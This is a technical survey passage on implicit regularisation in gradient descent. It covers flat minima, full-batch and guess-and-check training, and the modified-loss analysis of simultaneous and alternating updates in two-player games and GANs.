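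The theorems that link flatness to generalisation are narrow. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), bounds based on the stability of minima cover only a few settings, such as two-layer ReLU networks and diagonal linear networks, and remain sensitive to rescaling. Wen and colleagues note that bounds for more general architectures usually include other quantities, such as the norm or number of the parameters.

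Recent experiments on larger networks also count against a general rule that flatter minima generalise better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy and robustness. In artificial tasks, tightening the boundary between two classes could increase sharpness even though the models generalised perfectly. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams conclude that sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn, so a complicated but correct function may require a sharp minimum.

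### Training without gradient noise

Geiping and colleagues tested whether the noise from small batches was the cause, as Keskar and colleagues had proposed. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step. The network did badly with settings designed for small batches, so they changed the training procedure in stages.

| Training procedure | Steps | Validation accuracy |
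|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set length. The penalty, which Smith and colleagues derived for minibatch training, is added explicitly to the loss and computed over fixed blocks of images.

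These runs still used randomly shifted and mirrored images. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered versions of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for minibatch training on the same images. Good generalisation on this task therefore does not require random noise.

The experiment gives more support to the modified-loss account. With clipping, the full-batch run had a training loss similar to the minibatch run's, but its error was still about 6% instead of 4%. The penalty and the larger learning rate together closed that gap. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, and adding the penalty to minibatch training made no significant difference, as one would expect if minibatches already had the same effect.

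However, most of the original 20-point gap came from a failure to optimise, which longer training and clipping fixed. The penalty also didn't exactly match the implicit one, because its strength was proportional to the full-batch learning rate, which peaked at 0.8, while the minibatch rate peaked at 0.1. Geiping and colleagues removed only the noise. They still trained the network by gradient descent with large steps, so any bias from gradient descent itself remained.

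### Networks found by guessing

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients. Their "guess and check" method redraws every weight at random between $-1$ and 1 until the network classifies all its training examples correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of image from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images, because the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the number of examples.

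LeNet can fit such a training set perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But the guessed networks did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Wider networks did better than narrow ones, as they often do with ordinary training.

Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only at similar training losses, after normalising the weights of each layer. Without this matching, gradient descent would have looked much better, because most guesses that fit the data have a relatively high loss, and networks with lower losses did better on test images. With normalised weights, a low loss means that the network separates the training examples by a wide margin, so matching the losses removes some of the advantage that gradient descent would get from its known preference for wide margins.

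For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used gradient-free searches that alter an existing solution instead of guessing afresh. These also generalised about as well as gradient descent, but they don't sample solutions at random, so they are only indirect evidence. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes a similar pattern in a VGG network, where eleven gradient methods and two non-gradient methods differed in performance but all generalised far better than a linear model.

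### How much room simple functions take up

Chiang and colleagues explain their results by the *volume hypothesis*: among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't. An optimiser would then find a solution that generalises well without being biased towards one.

A short calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all parameter settings compute the correct function. These always fit the training data. A network that is wrong on at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If we draw a network at random from those that fit, then

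$$\Pr(\text{error} \ge \epsilon) \le \frac{(1-\epsilon)^n}{p}.$$

Even if $p$ is only $10^{-20}$, the chance of drawing a network with an error of 10% or more after 500 examples is at most about 0.13%. The number of parameters affects this bound only through $p$.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for ReLU networks with continuous weights. It assumes that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can approximate the true function, and draws a larger one, of width $W$ and depth $D$, uniformly from those that fit the data. The weights have a fixed maximum size, which avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found. The large network can contain a copy of the small one, and only the weights leading into that copy need to be nearly right. There are about $wWD$ of these, or roughly 5,000 out of more than 90,000 if $W = 100$, $D = 10$ and $w = 5$.

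Ignoring constants and logarithms, the resulting error is at most $wdWD/n$. This bound falls as the amount of data grows, and is smaller when a simpler network can fit the data. But it rises with $W$, so it doesn't explain why wider networks did better in Chiang and colleagues' experiments. Madhow and Wang extend the bound to training sets with some wrong labels, but it is then roughly $W$ times the fraction of wrong labels, so at a width of 100 it is uninformative once 1% of the labels are wrong.

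The fraction $p$ depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that Chiang and colleagues were wrong to credit the loss landscape, because ordinary networks tend to compute simple functions even with random weights. Guess and check still worked with a different loss function, but it failed with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

Guess and check also doesn't always generalise as well as gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, where gradient descent from a small initialisation tends to find low-rank solutions. It proves that guess and check generalises better as the number of factors grows but worse as they get wider, and that gradient descent outperforms it when the factors are wide.

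The volume hypothesis could also account for some of the evidence for flatness. The loss will often be flat within a large region of good solutions, so flatness and generalisation could be correlated without one causing the other. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the usual explanation combines two separate claims, that training finds minima with large volumes and that such minima generalise. It adds that neither claim explains why large datasets are needed. In the calculation above, data matter because each new example eliminates more of the bad solutions.

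### What a defender can still claim

Defenders of implicit regularisation have to give up the general rule that flatter minima generalise better, because it fails in theory for some simple networks and in practice for many large ones. They also have to give up the claim that networks need gradient descent to generalise at all, at least for tiny datasets. The volume hypothesis remains untested on datasets of ordinary size, which matter most, because nobody can run guess and check on them.

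There is much stronger evidence that the training procedure affects generalisation. The networks that Das and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent all fitted their training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy depended heavily on the scale of the starting weights. If training drew uniformly from all the solutions that fit, the starting weights would not matter. Training therefore differs greatly from such a draw, at least for that network and optimiser.

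Defenders can also point to biases that help on certain kinds of data, such as a preference for low rank when the true matrix has low rank. In the image networks that Smith and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues studied, penalising the gradients of small groups of examples recovered part of the benefit of minibatch training. These claims concern the gradient norm and the path of training more than the sharpness of the final minimum. They also leave much of generalisation to be explained by the architecture and the data.

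## What a simultaneous step adds in a two-player game

When gradient descent minimises a single loss, the error from its finite step size acts as a penalty on large gradients. Rosca and colleagues extended the derivation to two players who update simultaneously. They found that in a zero-sum game, each player's modified loss still penalises that player's own gradient norm but also rewards a larger gradient norm for the opponent.

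### Self terms and interaction terms

Suppose one player controls $x$ and has the loss $L_1(x, y)$, while the other controls $y$ and has the loss $L_2(x, y)$. Both $x$ and $y$ may be vectors. With a shared learning rate $h$, a simultaneous step takes them to

$$x - h\nabla_x L_1, \qquad y - h\nabla_y L_2,$$

with both gradients computed at the old $(x, y)$. As in the one-loss case, we look for a flow with a small correction that follows this step more closely:

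$$\dot x = -\nabla_x L_1 + h\,a(x, y), \qquad \dot y = -\nabla_y L_2 + h\,b(x, y).$$

Along the flow, player $x$'s gradient changes for two reasons: $x$ moves, and so does $y$. After time $h$, $x$ has therefore reached

$$x - h\nabla_x L_1 + h^2\big(a + \tfrac12\nabla^2_{xx}L_1\nabla_x L_1 + \tfrac12\nabla^2_{xy}L_1\nabla_y L_2\big) + O(h^3),$$

where $\nabla^2_{xy}L_1$ holds the mixed second derivatives. The discrete step has no term in $h^2$, so the bracket must be zero:

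$$a = \underbrace{-\tfrac12\nabla^2_{xx}L_1\nabla_x L_1}_{\text{self term}}\;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac12\nabla^2_{xy}L_1\nabla_y L_2}_{\text{interaction term}}.$$

Exchanging the players' roles gives $b$. As with one loss, the error after one step is then of order $h^3$.

The self term equals $-\tfrac14\nabla_x\|\nabla_x L_1\|^2$, which is the penalty from supervised learning applied to the player's own parameters. The interaction term is new. It arises because a simultaneous step ignores the opponent's movement during the step. That movement changes player $x$'s loss by about

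$$\Delta = -h\,\nabla_y L_1\cdot\nabla_y L_2.$$

Under the flow, player $x$ responds to this change as it happens, so over the step it descends roughly $L_1 + \tfrac12\Delta$. In the discrete step, it descends $L_1$ with $y$ held fixed. To match the discrete step, the correction must subtract the extra $\tfrac12\Delta$, treating the opponent's move as given. This pushes player $x$ towards places where the opponent's move helps it less or hurts it more.

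In terms of the simultaneous gradient $\xi$ and the game Jacobian $J$, the two corrections together are $-\tfrac12J\xi$, and the modified flow is

$$\dot w = -\xi - \tfrac h2 J\xi.$$

With a single player, this is the flow that Barrett and Dherin found. Any point where $\xi = 0$ remains a stationary point of the modified flow, as minima do in supervised learning, but the players may no longer be attracted to it.

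### Zero-sum and common-payoff games

In a zero-sum game, let $x$ minimise $f$ and $y$ maximise it, so that $L_1 = f$ and $L_2 = -f$. Player $x$'s interaction term becomes $+\tfrac12\nabla^2_{xy}f\,\nabla_y f$, which is $\tfrac14\nabla_x\|\nabla_y f\|^2$. Both corrections are now gradients, so each player has a modified loss:

$$\tilde L_1 = f + \frac h4\|\nabla_x f\|^2 - \frac h4\|\nabla_y f\|^2,$$

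$$\tilde L_2 = -f - \frac h4\|\nabla_x f\|^2 + \frac h4\|\nabla_y f\|^2.$$

The two modified losses still add up to zero, so the players are in effect playing a slightly different zero-sum game, in which each benefits where the other player's gradient is large. This follows from the meaning of $\Delta$, because player $y$'s step raises $f$ by about $h\|\nabla_y f\|^2$, which hurts player $x$ more where $\nabla_y f$ is large.

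In a common-payoff game, $L_1 = L_2 = E$, and the interaction term has the opposite sign. Both players then have the modified loss

$$E + \frac h4\|\nabla_x E\|^2 + \frac h4\|\nabla_y E\|^2 = E + \frac h4\|\nabla E\|^2,$$

which is exactly the supervised result, as it must be for plain gradient descent on $E$. The familiar penalty therefore already contains interaction terms. If two players each control half of a network's weights, part of the penalty on each half comes from ignoring how the other half moves. The penalty becomes partly a reward in a zero-sum game because the other half is now moving the wrong way.

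### Discrete steps on f = xy

When $x$ minimises $xy$ and $y$ maximises it, a simultaneous step leads to $x - hy$ and $y + hx$. Squaring and adding these gives

$$(x - hy)^2 + (y + hx)^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2),$$

so every step takes the players further from the equilibrium at the origin. The original flow misses this completely, since it conserves $x^2 + y^2$. The modified flow is

$$\dot x = -y + \tfrac h2x, \qquad \dot y = x + \tfrac h2y.$$

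Along this flow, $x^2 + y^2$ grows at the rate $h(x^2 + y^2)$, so it increases by a factor of $e^{h^2}$ over time $h$, the duration of one step.

| Growth of $x^2 + y^2$ at $h = 0.1$ | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.0100 | 2.70 |
| Modified flow | 1.0101 | 2.72 |
| Original flow | 1 | 1 |

All of this drift comes from the interaction terms. Player $x$ can't change its own gradient, $y$, so its self term is zero. Its opponent's gradient is $x$, and player $x$'s modified loss decreases as that gradient gets larger, which pushes player $x$ away from the origin. The same happens to player $y$. Halving the learning rate halves the rate of growth per unit of time, but no positive learning rate stops the growth.

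Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, use this game to compare the two kinds of flow. The uncorrected flow wrongly predicts that the players cycle, while the corrected flow spirals outwards as the steps do. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) extends to Adam the known divergence of plain gradient steps on bilinear games, the simplest of which is $xy$.

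A very small GAN behaves similarly. In the *Dirac-GAN*, which Mescheder and colleagues introduced in 2018, every real data point is zero, the generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a single number $\phi$. The game is $\ell(\theta\phi)$ plus a constant, where $\ell$ depends on the type of GAN. The original flow conserves $\theta^2 + \phi^2$, but a simultaneous step multiplies it by $1 + h^2\ell'(\theta\phi)^2$. Rosca and colleagues show that $\theta^2 + \phi^2$ also grows under the modified flow. With the usual logarithmic loss, $\ell'$ is ½ at the equilibrium, so near the equilibrium $\theta^2 + \phi^2$ grows by about 0.25% per step at $h = 0.1$.

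### How rotation can make an equilibrium unstable

The original flow on $xy$ does not converge in the first place. In games where it does, the interaction terms can still prevent the discrete steps from converging. Near an equilibrium, a small displacement $u$ follows

$$\dot u = -\big(J + \tfrac h2J^2\big)u.$$

If $J$ has an eigenvalue $p + qi$, the original flow attracts the players at the rate $p$ in the corresponding directions, and the modified flow attracts them at the rate

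$$p + \tfrac h2(p^2 - q^2).$$

With one loss, $J$ is symmetric and $q$ is zero, so this correction can only strengthen the attraction to a minimum. In a game, $q$ measures rotation, and fast rotation weakens or reverses the attraction.

Grosse's game $\tfrac12x^2 + 10xy - \tfrac12y^2$ has eigenvalues $1 \pm 10i$. Its original flow converges, but the modified flow predicts that simultaneous steps stop converging once the learning rate $h$ exceeds $2/99$ (about 0.0202). The true limit is $2/101$ (about 0.0198). Without the $10xy$ term, the limit would be 2, so the rotation caused by this term reduces the maximum learning rate by a factor of about 100.

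The small gap between 0.0202 and 0.0198 comes from the higher-order terms that the modified flow leaves out. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* extends the series to all orders, ignoring derivatives of the gradient beyond the first. The resulting flow converges if

$$(1 - hp)^2 + (hq)^2 < 1$$

for every eigenvalue, which is equivalent to a limit that Mescheder and colleagues had already derived from the discrete steps themselves. So for judging stability near a known equilibrium, the continuous approach adds little that the discrete one didn't provide. Its advantage is that it also describes the players' path far from any equilibrium, and splits the drift into parts that one can study separately.

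### Players who take turns

Suppose player $x$ now moves first and player $y$ computes its gradient afterwards. Nothing changes for player $x$, which still sees the old $y$. Player $y$ moves to

$$y - h\nabla_y L_2 + h^2\,\nabla^2_{yx}L_2\nabla_x L_1 + O(h^3),$$

where the additional term accounts for the move that $x$ has just made. Matching the flow to this step gives

$$b = -\tfrac12\nabla^2_{yy}L_2\nabla_y L_2 + \tfrac12\nabla^2_{yx}L_2\nabla_x L_1.$$

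For player $y$, the self term is the same in simultaneous and alternating steps, but the interaction term has the opposite sign. Under the flow, $y$'s update uses the opponent's position halfway through its move, on average. A simultaneous step uses the position before the move, which is half a move too early, and an alternating step uses the position after it, which is half a move too late. The interaction term changes sign because these two errors are equal and opposite.

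In a zero-sum game, player $y$'s modified loss becomes

$$\tilde L_2 = -f + \frac h4\|\nabla_x f\|^2 + \frac h4\|\nabla_y f\|^2,$$

so it now penalises both gradient norms. Player $x$'s modified loss still rewards a large $\|\nabla_y f\|$, and the modified game is no longer zero-sum. In a common-payoff game the change goes the other way, and player $y$'s modified loss rewards a large gradient for player $x$. The table shows how each player's modified loss treats the opponent's gradient norm when learning rates are equal.

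| Game | Simultaneous, either player | Alternating, first to move | Alternating, second to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | rewarded | rewarded | penalised |
| Common payoff | penalised | penalised | rewarded |

On $f = xy$, the two interaction terms now cancel each other's effect on the size of the orbit. Alternating steps conserve

$$x^2 - hxy + y^2$$

exactly, and so does their modified flow. For $h = 0.1$ this describes an ellipse about 5% longer than it is wide. The players neither approach the origin nor escape, so taking turns removes the outward drift without producing convergence.

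If the underlying game attracts the players, alternating their steps can be enough to make them converge. In Grosse's game, alternating steps converge for any $h$ below $2/11$, or about 0.18, nine times the limit for simultaneous steps. At $h = 0.1$, alternating steps bring the players about 10% closer to the equilibrium per step on average, while simultaneous steps take them about 35% further away.

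Rosca and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with the flow $\dot x = -0.09x + y$, $\dot y = 0.09y - x$ and a learning rate of 0.2. Simultaneous steps diverge and alternating steps converge, as the modified flows predict. The original flow has purely imaginary eigenvalues, so it circles the equilibrium rather than converging to it, although they present the example as a case in which the drift destabilises a stable equilibrium. Grosse's game is a better example of that effect.

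The common-payoff prediction was also tested on MNIST, with a fully connected network whose early and late layers belonged to different players. With equal learning rates, alternating updates led to larger gradients for the input layers, an unstable loss and worse performance than simultaneous updates. The result comes from only one small network, but it is informative because alternating updates are usually considered safer.

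Alternating steps can disrupt a useful bias, as in the two-parameter model with loss $\tfrac12(1 - ab)^2$. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, simultaneous steps keep them equal and lead to a flattest solution. A single alternating step from $(0.5, 0.5)$ with $h = 0.1$ makes them unequal, giving about $(0.5375, 0.5393)$.

A player may also take several steps per turn. If player $x$ takes $m$ steps of size $h/m$, its self coefficient falls from $h/4$ to $h/(4m)$, because smaller steps follow the player's own changing gradient more closely. Its interaction coefficient stays the same, because the opponent doesn't move until the turn is over.

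### Unequal learning rates

GAN trainers often give the two players different learning rates, say $h_x$ and $h_y$. In their derivation, Rosca and colleagues compare each player's step with a flow that has run for that player's own learning rate, so $x$ is read off at time $h_x$ and $y$ at time $h_y$. For alternating steps in a zero-sum game, with $x$ moving first, the second player's modified loss is then

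$$\tilde L_2 = -f + \frac{2h_x - h_y}{4}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 + \frac{h_y}{4}\|\nabla_y f\|^2.$$

The middle term, which is the interaction term, is a penalty if $h_x$ is more than half of $h_y$, and a reward if it is less. With $h_x = 0.1$ and $h_y = 0.4$, for example, the coefficient is $-0.05$. This change of sign suggests that alternation loses some of its benefit if the first player learns much more slowly than the second.

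But the threshold of one half depends on the use of two clocks. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* gives an alternative derivation with one clock, in which the flow moves each player at a speed proportional to its learning rate. Dividing out that speed, the second player's modified loss is

$$-f + \frac{h_x}{4}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 + \frac{h_y}{4}\|\nabla_y f\|^2,$$

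and the interaction term is a penalty for every ratio. The thesis regards both versions as valid, since both match a single step to the same order, and leaves open which describes many steps better.

For $f = xy$, one can settle this by direct calculation. Whatever the two learning rates, alternating steps conserve

$$\frac{x^2}{h_x} + \frac{y^2}{h_y} - xy,$$

so the players stay on a closed curve as long as $h_xh_y < 4$. The one-clock flow conserves the same quantity. The two-clock equations, if one follows them as an ordinary flow, spiral outwards when $h_y > h_x$ and inwards when $h_x > h_y$, and the actual players do neither. The reason is that after one step the two-clock method has read $x$ and $y$ at different times, so the next step starts from a point that need not lie on the path the flow was following.

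Giving each player its own clock also affects the error of *Runge–Kutta 4*, a standard solver for differential equations that combines four gradient evaluations per step. Its one-step error is normally of order $h^5$, but with unequal learning rates it gains an interaction term of order $h^2$. Rosca and colleagues therefore use equal rates whenever they compare Runge–Kutta 4 with gradient descent.

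With simultaneous steps, the choice of clock affects only the strength of the interaction terms and not their sign. On one clock, player $x$'s modified loss is

$$f + \frac{h_x}{4}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 - \frac{h_y}{4}\|\nabla_y f\|^2,$$

and player $y$'s is its exact negative, so the modified game remains zero-sum apart from the players' different speeds. On two clocks it doesn't. The sign flip at a ratio of one half is thus a correct statement about one way of describing a single step, and probably a poor guide to how a long run will behave.

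### Games without a modified loss

Most games are neither zero-sum nor common-payoff, and the usual form of GAN training is one of them. The modified flow exists for any smooth game, but a modified loss may not. Player $x$'s interaction term contains $\nabla^2_{xy}L_1\nabla_y L_2$, and the obvious candidate for a function with this gradient is the product $\nabla_y L_1\cdot\nabla_y L_2$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is

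$$\nabla^2_{xy}L_1\nabla_y L_2 + \nabla^2_{xy}L_2\nabla_y L_1.$$

If $L_2 = \pm L_1$, the two parts of the product's gradient are equal, so half the product has the required gradient. Otherwise the second part is unwanted, and in general no other function has the required gradient either.

For instance, let player $x$ control two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with losses $L_1 = x_1y$ and $L_2 = x_2y$. The modified flow for player $x$ is

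$$\dot x_1 = -y - \tfrac h2x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = 0.$$

A modified loss would need to have derivative $y + \tfrac h2x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ but not depend on $x_2$, which is impossible. A player with only one parameter always has a modified loss, since any continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another function. When a player has no modified loss, one can still study the flow, but one can't say what quantity the finite steps implicitly penalise.

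Rosca and Deisenroth repair this with the device they also used for minibatches, a correction that depends on the point $(x_n, y_n)$ where the step begins. They hold the opponent's gradient at its value there, $g_n = \nabla_y L_2(x_n, y_n)$. Since $g_n$ is a constant, $\nabla^2_{xy}L_1\,g_n$ is simply the gradient of $\nabla_y L_1\cdot g_n$, and player $x$ has the modified loss

$$\tilde L_{1,n} = L_1 + h\Big(\tfrac14\|\nabla_x L_1\|^2 + \tfrac12\nabla_y L_1\cdot g_n\Big).$$

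In the example above, this is $x_1y + \tfrac h2x_1x_{2,n}$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $x$. Its gradient gives the right step, because $x_{2,n}$ is now a fixed number.

Rosca and Deisenroth print the coefficient of the self term as ½, and the thesis repeats this, but it must be ¼. Their own modified flow contains $-\tfrac14\nabla_x\|\nabla_x L_1\|^2$, and without an opponent the formula has to reduce to the supervised penalty $\tfrac h4\|\nabla L\|^2$. On the quadratic loss with $h\lambda = 0.2$, a gradient step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8, while the flow multiplies it by 0.803 if the coefficient is ¼ and by 0.787 if it is ½. A coefficient of ½ would be correct if the player's own gradient were also held at its starting value, as in $\tfrac12\nabla_x L_1\cdot\nabla_x L_1(x_n, y_n)$, which may explain the error.

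The drawback of the repair is that the loss changes at every step. A fixed modified loss describes a bias that persists throughout training, so its minima can be studied. A loss that depends on the latest iterate describes only the bias of the next step and doesn't directly show where training ends up. In zero-sum games, this changing loss agrees with the fixed version at the start of each step.

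The repaired formula makes it possible to compare the two common forms of GAN. Take player $x$ to be the discriminator and $y$ the generator's parameters. Let $D$ be the discriminator's output on a fake image now, and $D'$ its output on a fake image at the start of the step. The interaction part of the discriminator's modified loss is an average, over pairs of fakes, of

$$-\frac h2\,c\;\nabla_y D\cdot\nabla_y D',$$

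where the weight $c$ is $\frac{1}{(1-D)(1-D')}$ in the zero-sum GAN and $\frac{1}{(1-D)D'}$ when the generator instead maximises $\log D$. The minus sign means that the step favours discriminators that the generator could fool further by repeating its last move. Rosca and Deisenroth give the term a plus sign and conclude the opposite, that it turns the new gradients away from the old ones. However, they have the discriminator minimise the expression it is supposed to maximise. Only the minus sign agrees with the zero-sum result, in which each player's modified loss rewards a large gradient for the opponent.

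Their argument about the weights does not depend on this sign. They expect a strong effect in the zero-sum GAN, because the fakes that fool the discriminator have the largest weights and also dominate the generator's update. They expect a weak effect with the other loss, because the generator's update then depends mostly on fakes that the discriminator rejects, for which $1/(1-D)$ is close to its minimum of 1.

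This is suggestive at best. If the discriminator gives every fake a probability of 0.01, $c$ is about 1.02 in the zero-sum GAN and about 101 in the other, so the supposedly weak term is about 100 times as large there. The generator's own steps are also about 100 times as large, and the formula alone doesn't show whether the larger term or the larger steps matter more for training.

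## Whether the added terms help or harm training

In a zero-sum game, the interaction terms can make simultaneous updates diverge even when the original flow converges. In GAN experiments, removing the interaction terms generally improved the images, but the benefit depended on the learning rates, the order of the updates and the generator's loss.

### The largest stable step

Near an equilibrium, simultaneous steps converge if $(1-hp)^2 + (hq)^2 < 1$ for every eigenvalue $p + qi$ of the game Jacobian, where $p$ is the rate of attraction and $q$ the rate of rotation. For positive $p$, Letcher and colleagues solve this condition for the learning rate:

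$$h < \frac{2p}{p^2+q^2}.$$

Without rotation, the largest stable step is $2/p$, as for a single loss, where $p$ is the rate of attraction. When the speed of rotation $q$ is much larger than $p$, the limit is about $2p/q^2$, so doubling $q$ cuts it to a quarter.

Changing one sign in the example that Rosca and colleagues plotted gives a *damped rotation*, which spirals slowly inwards:

$$\dot x = -0.09x + y, \qquad \dot y = -x - 0.09y.$$

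This is the flow of the zero-sum game $0.045x^2 - xy - 0.045y^2$, with $x$ minimising and $y$ maximising. The eigenvalues of its game Jacobian are $0.09 \pm i$, so simultaneous steps converge only for learning rates below $0.18/1.0081$, or about 0.179. At a learning rate of 0.2, each simultaneous step increases the distance to the origin by about 0.2%, so the distance grows more than eightfold over 1,000 steps. Alternating steps at the same rate reduce the distance by an average of 1.8% each, almost exactly as much as the flow does in the same time. Alternating steps converge for any learning rate below about 1.83.

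One can separate the contributions of the self and interaction terms by adding up the rates at which the flow expands in all directions. For a zero-sum game $f$ with equal learning rates, Rosca and colleagues find that simultaneous steps change this total by

$$-\frac h2\big(\|\nabla^2_{xx}f\|_F^2 + \|\nabla^2_{yy}f\|_F^2\big) + h\,\|\nabla^2_{xy}f\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The self terms produce the first part, which is never positive, and the interaction terms produce the second, which is never negative. In the damped rotation, the original flow has a total of $-0.18$. The self terms add $-0.0016$ and the interaction terms add 0.2, so the total becomes positive and the players diverge. With alternating steps and equal learning rates, the two players' interaction terms cancel in this sum. A positive total guarantees instability, but a negative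 one doesn't guarantee stability, because strong attraction in some directions can hide expansion in another.

A small enough step avoids the problem in most games. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* that simultaneous steps converge to a local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game if they start nearby, the steps are small enough, and no eigenvalue has a real part of zero. The eigenvalue condition excludes $f = xy$, where simultaneous steps diverge at every step size. Their proof uses step sizes below $p/(p^2+q^2)$, which is half the exact limit.

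For a single pair of eigenvalues $p \pm qi$, this half-limit is also the learning rate at which simultaneous steps converge fastest. In the damped rotation it is about 0.089, and each step brings the players only 0.4% closer to the origin. Reducing the distance by a factor of ten takes about 570 of these steps, compared with about 130 alternating steps at a learning rate of 0.2. So even when the interaction terms don't cause divergence, they can make training much slower.

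The limit is hard to locate for a real GAN. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that under certain conditions, small simultaneous steps are stable near the equilibria of the original GAN. Letcher and colleagues cite a later objection that these conditions are very strong. Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that the Wasserstein GAN, a variant with a different loss, can circle its equilibrium without converging. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) studies a simplified GAN with an unconstrained generator and a *kernel* discriminator, which is linear in a fixed set of features. Stability in this simplified GAN depends on the kernel's width, the amount of regularisation and both learning rates.

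### Whether games train at the edge of stability

For a single loss, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* found that the sharpness often rises to $2/h$ and stays there. Nobody seems to have shown that training in games also settles at its stability limit. A test would have to check whether the largest value of $h(p^2+q^2)/2p$ across the eigenvalues rises to 1 during training and then levels off. This is harder than tracking sharpness, because a small eigenvalue with almost no attraction can become unstable before the largest one does.

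It is also doubtful that the explanation for a single loss applies to games. With a single loss, the parameters jump across a valley at every step, and on average these jumps act as a gradient step that lowers the sharpness. In the damped rotation at its limit, the players take about 35 steps to complete a turn. Averaging over a turn still leaves a small net movement, but it combines third derivatives of two different losses and need not be the gradient of any function. This movement might or might not carry the players towards a region with a higher limit.

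### GANs trained with plain gradient steps

Rosca and colleagues tested their theory by training GANs to generate images like those in CIFAR-10. They used the original zero-sum loss and convolutional networks with *spectral normalisation*, which divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value. The generator and discriminator each had millions of parameters. So that the theory would apply, they trained with stochastic gradient descent without momentum, on batches of 128 images. With Adam, the same networks reached an Inception Score of about 7.5, which served as the baseline.

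The experiments used four learning rates for each player and five random seeds for each combination, excluding pairs of learning rates that differed by more than a factor of ten. (The main text and the supplement list different rates, with maxima of 0.05 and 0.01.) Either list allows 14 pairs, and therefore 70 runs. The learning curves show only the best 10% of models for each method, so each curve represents about seven runs. The curves are useful for seeing what a method can achieve with good settings, but they are little help in judging how often it fails. Separate plots show the spread over all the runs.

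Simultaneous updates did substantially worse than alternating ones and were much more sensitive to the learning rates. Most of the models trained with simultaneous updates did not learn at all. A GAN trained with a squared-error loss instead gave similar results. One would expect these results from the signs of the interaction terms, but alternating updates also let the generator respond to a more recent discriminator, and the comparison can't separate that advantage from the effect of the modified losses. The two may well be the same effect described in different ways.

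When the learning rates were equal, the Runge–Kutta 4 solver had almost no drift and produced better images than gradient descent. This is more direct evidence that the drift was harmful, although each Runge–Kutta step uses four gradient evaluations. Restricting the comparison to equal rates also leaves only 20 runs per method, so the best 10% would be just two runs.

In supervised learning, by contrast, more drift tends to help. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* describes experiments with a learning rate of

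$$h = \frac{2}{\|H\hat g\|^{\,k}},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, $\hat g$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and the power $k$ controls how strongly the learning rate reacts to drift. Smaller values of $k$ allowed more drift. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, more drift went with higher test accuracy but less stable training, and on CIFAR-10 it also went with lower average sharpness. Smaller $k$ generally means larger steps as well, so these experiments don't isolate the drift. But the contrast with GANs is what one would expect if the self terms are useful and the interaction terms are not.

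### The ratio of the learning rates

In these GANs the discriminator is updated first, so Rosca and colleagues expected alternating updates to work best when the discriminator's learning rate was more than half the generator's. To test this, they drew five discriminator learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01 and combined each with six learning-rate ratios from 0.1 to 5.

Ratios above 0.5 worked best with alternating updates but had no advantage with simultaneous updates, where the theory predicts no change of sign. The squared-error GAN also did best at ratios of 0.5 and above, with less variation between runs.

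The predicted threshold disappears if both players are described on the same time scale, so this result is weaker confirmation than it appears. The experiment also set the discriminator's learning rate first, so a ratio of 0.1 made the generator's learning rate ten times as large, up to 0.1. Training with such large steps might fail for reasons unrelated to the interaction terms. The simultaneous runs are a useful control, but most of them failed whatever the ratio, so any advantage may have been hard to detect.

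### Cancelling the interaction terms

A better test removes only the interaction terms. For simultaneous steps, Rosca and colleagues cancelled them by adding $\tfrac{h_D}{4}\|g_G\|^2$ to the discriminator's loss and $\tfrac{h_G}{4}\|g_D\|^2$ to the generator's, where $g_D$ and $g_G$ are the gradients of the GAN's value $V$ with respect to the discriminator's and generator's parameters, and $h_D$ and $h_G$ are the two networks' learning rates. The penalties also introduce drift, but it is of higher order in the learning rate.

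Estimating these penalties by squaring the gradient of one batch would also penalise the batch's random noise, because the square of an average gradient differs from the average of the squared gradients. Rosca and colleagues avoid this by multiplying gradients from two independent sets of samples.

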